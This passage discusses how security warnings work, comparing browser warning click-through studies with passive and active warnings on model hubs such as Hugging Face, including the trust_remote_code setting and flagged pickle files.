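In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that the browsers Chrome and Firefox displayed during ordinary use in May and June 2013. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malware and phishing, and Chrome users past about a quarter. For warnings that the browser couldn't establish a secure connection, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Users can thus respond very differently to warnings about the same kind of problem, although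 Akhawe and Felt couldn't determine which differences between the browsers or their users were responsible.

The distinction between active and passive warnings probably applies to model hubs. Hugging Face's repository warning and file labels are passive, because a visitor can download the file without responding to them. A step that asked the visitor to confirm the download would be harder to miss.

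The percentages for browser warnings don't apply to model hubs. Browser warnings about malware and phishing had few false alarms, so people had good reason to believe them. A browser also warns people just before it opens the page, while a hub may show its warning months before a program loads the file, and perhaps to someone other than the person running the program. Leaving a suspicious website is usually easy, but a developer who gives up a model may have to find another, test it and change the program.

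Clicking past a browser warning also covers only one visit, whereas a confirmation setting in a program applies every time the program runs. Asking people to make a decision doesn't guarantee that they understand it. The developers who misunderstood `trust_remote_code` were given an active choice and still didn't know what they were allowing.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting warnings or approval steps into the functions that download models, so that developers who never open a model's page would still see them. The effect would depend on which flags triggered them. In the sample of 8,859 pickles, interrupting downloads only for files flagged "unsafe" would have affected 21. Including "caution" would have raised that to 3,019, about a third of the sample, and developers interrupted that often would probably soon turn the interruptions off.
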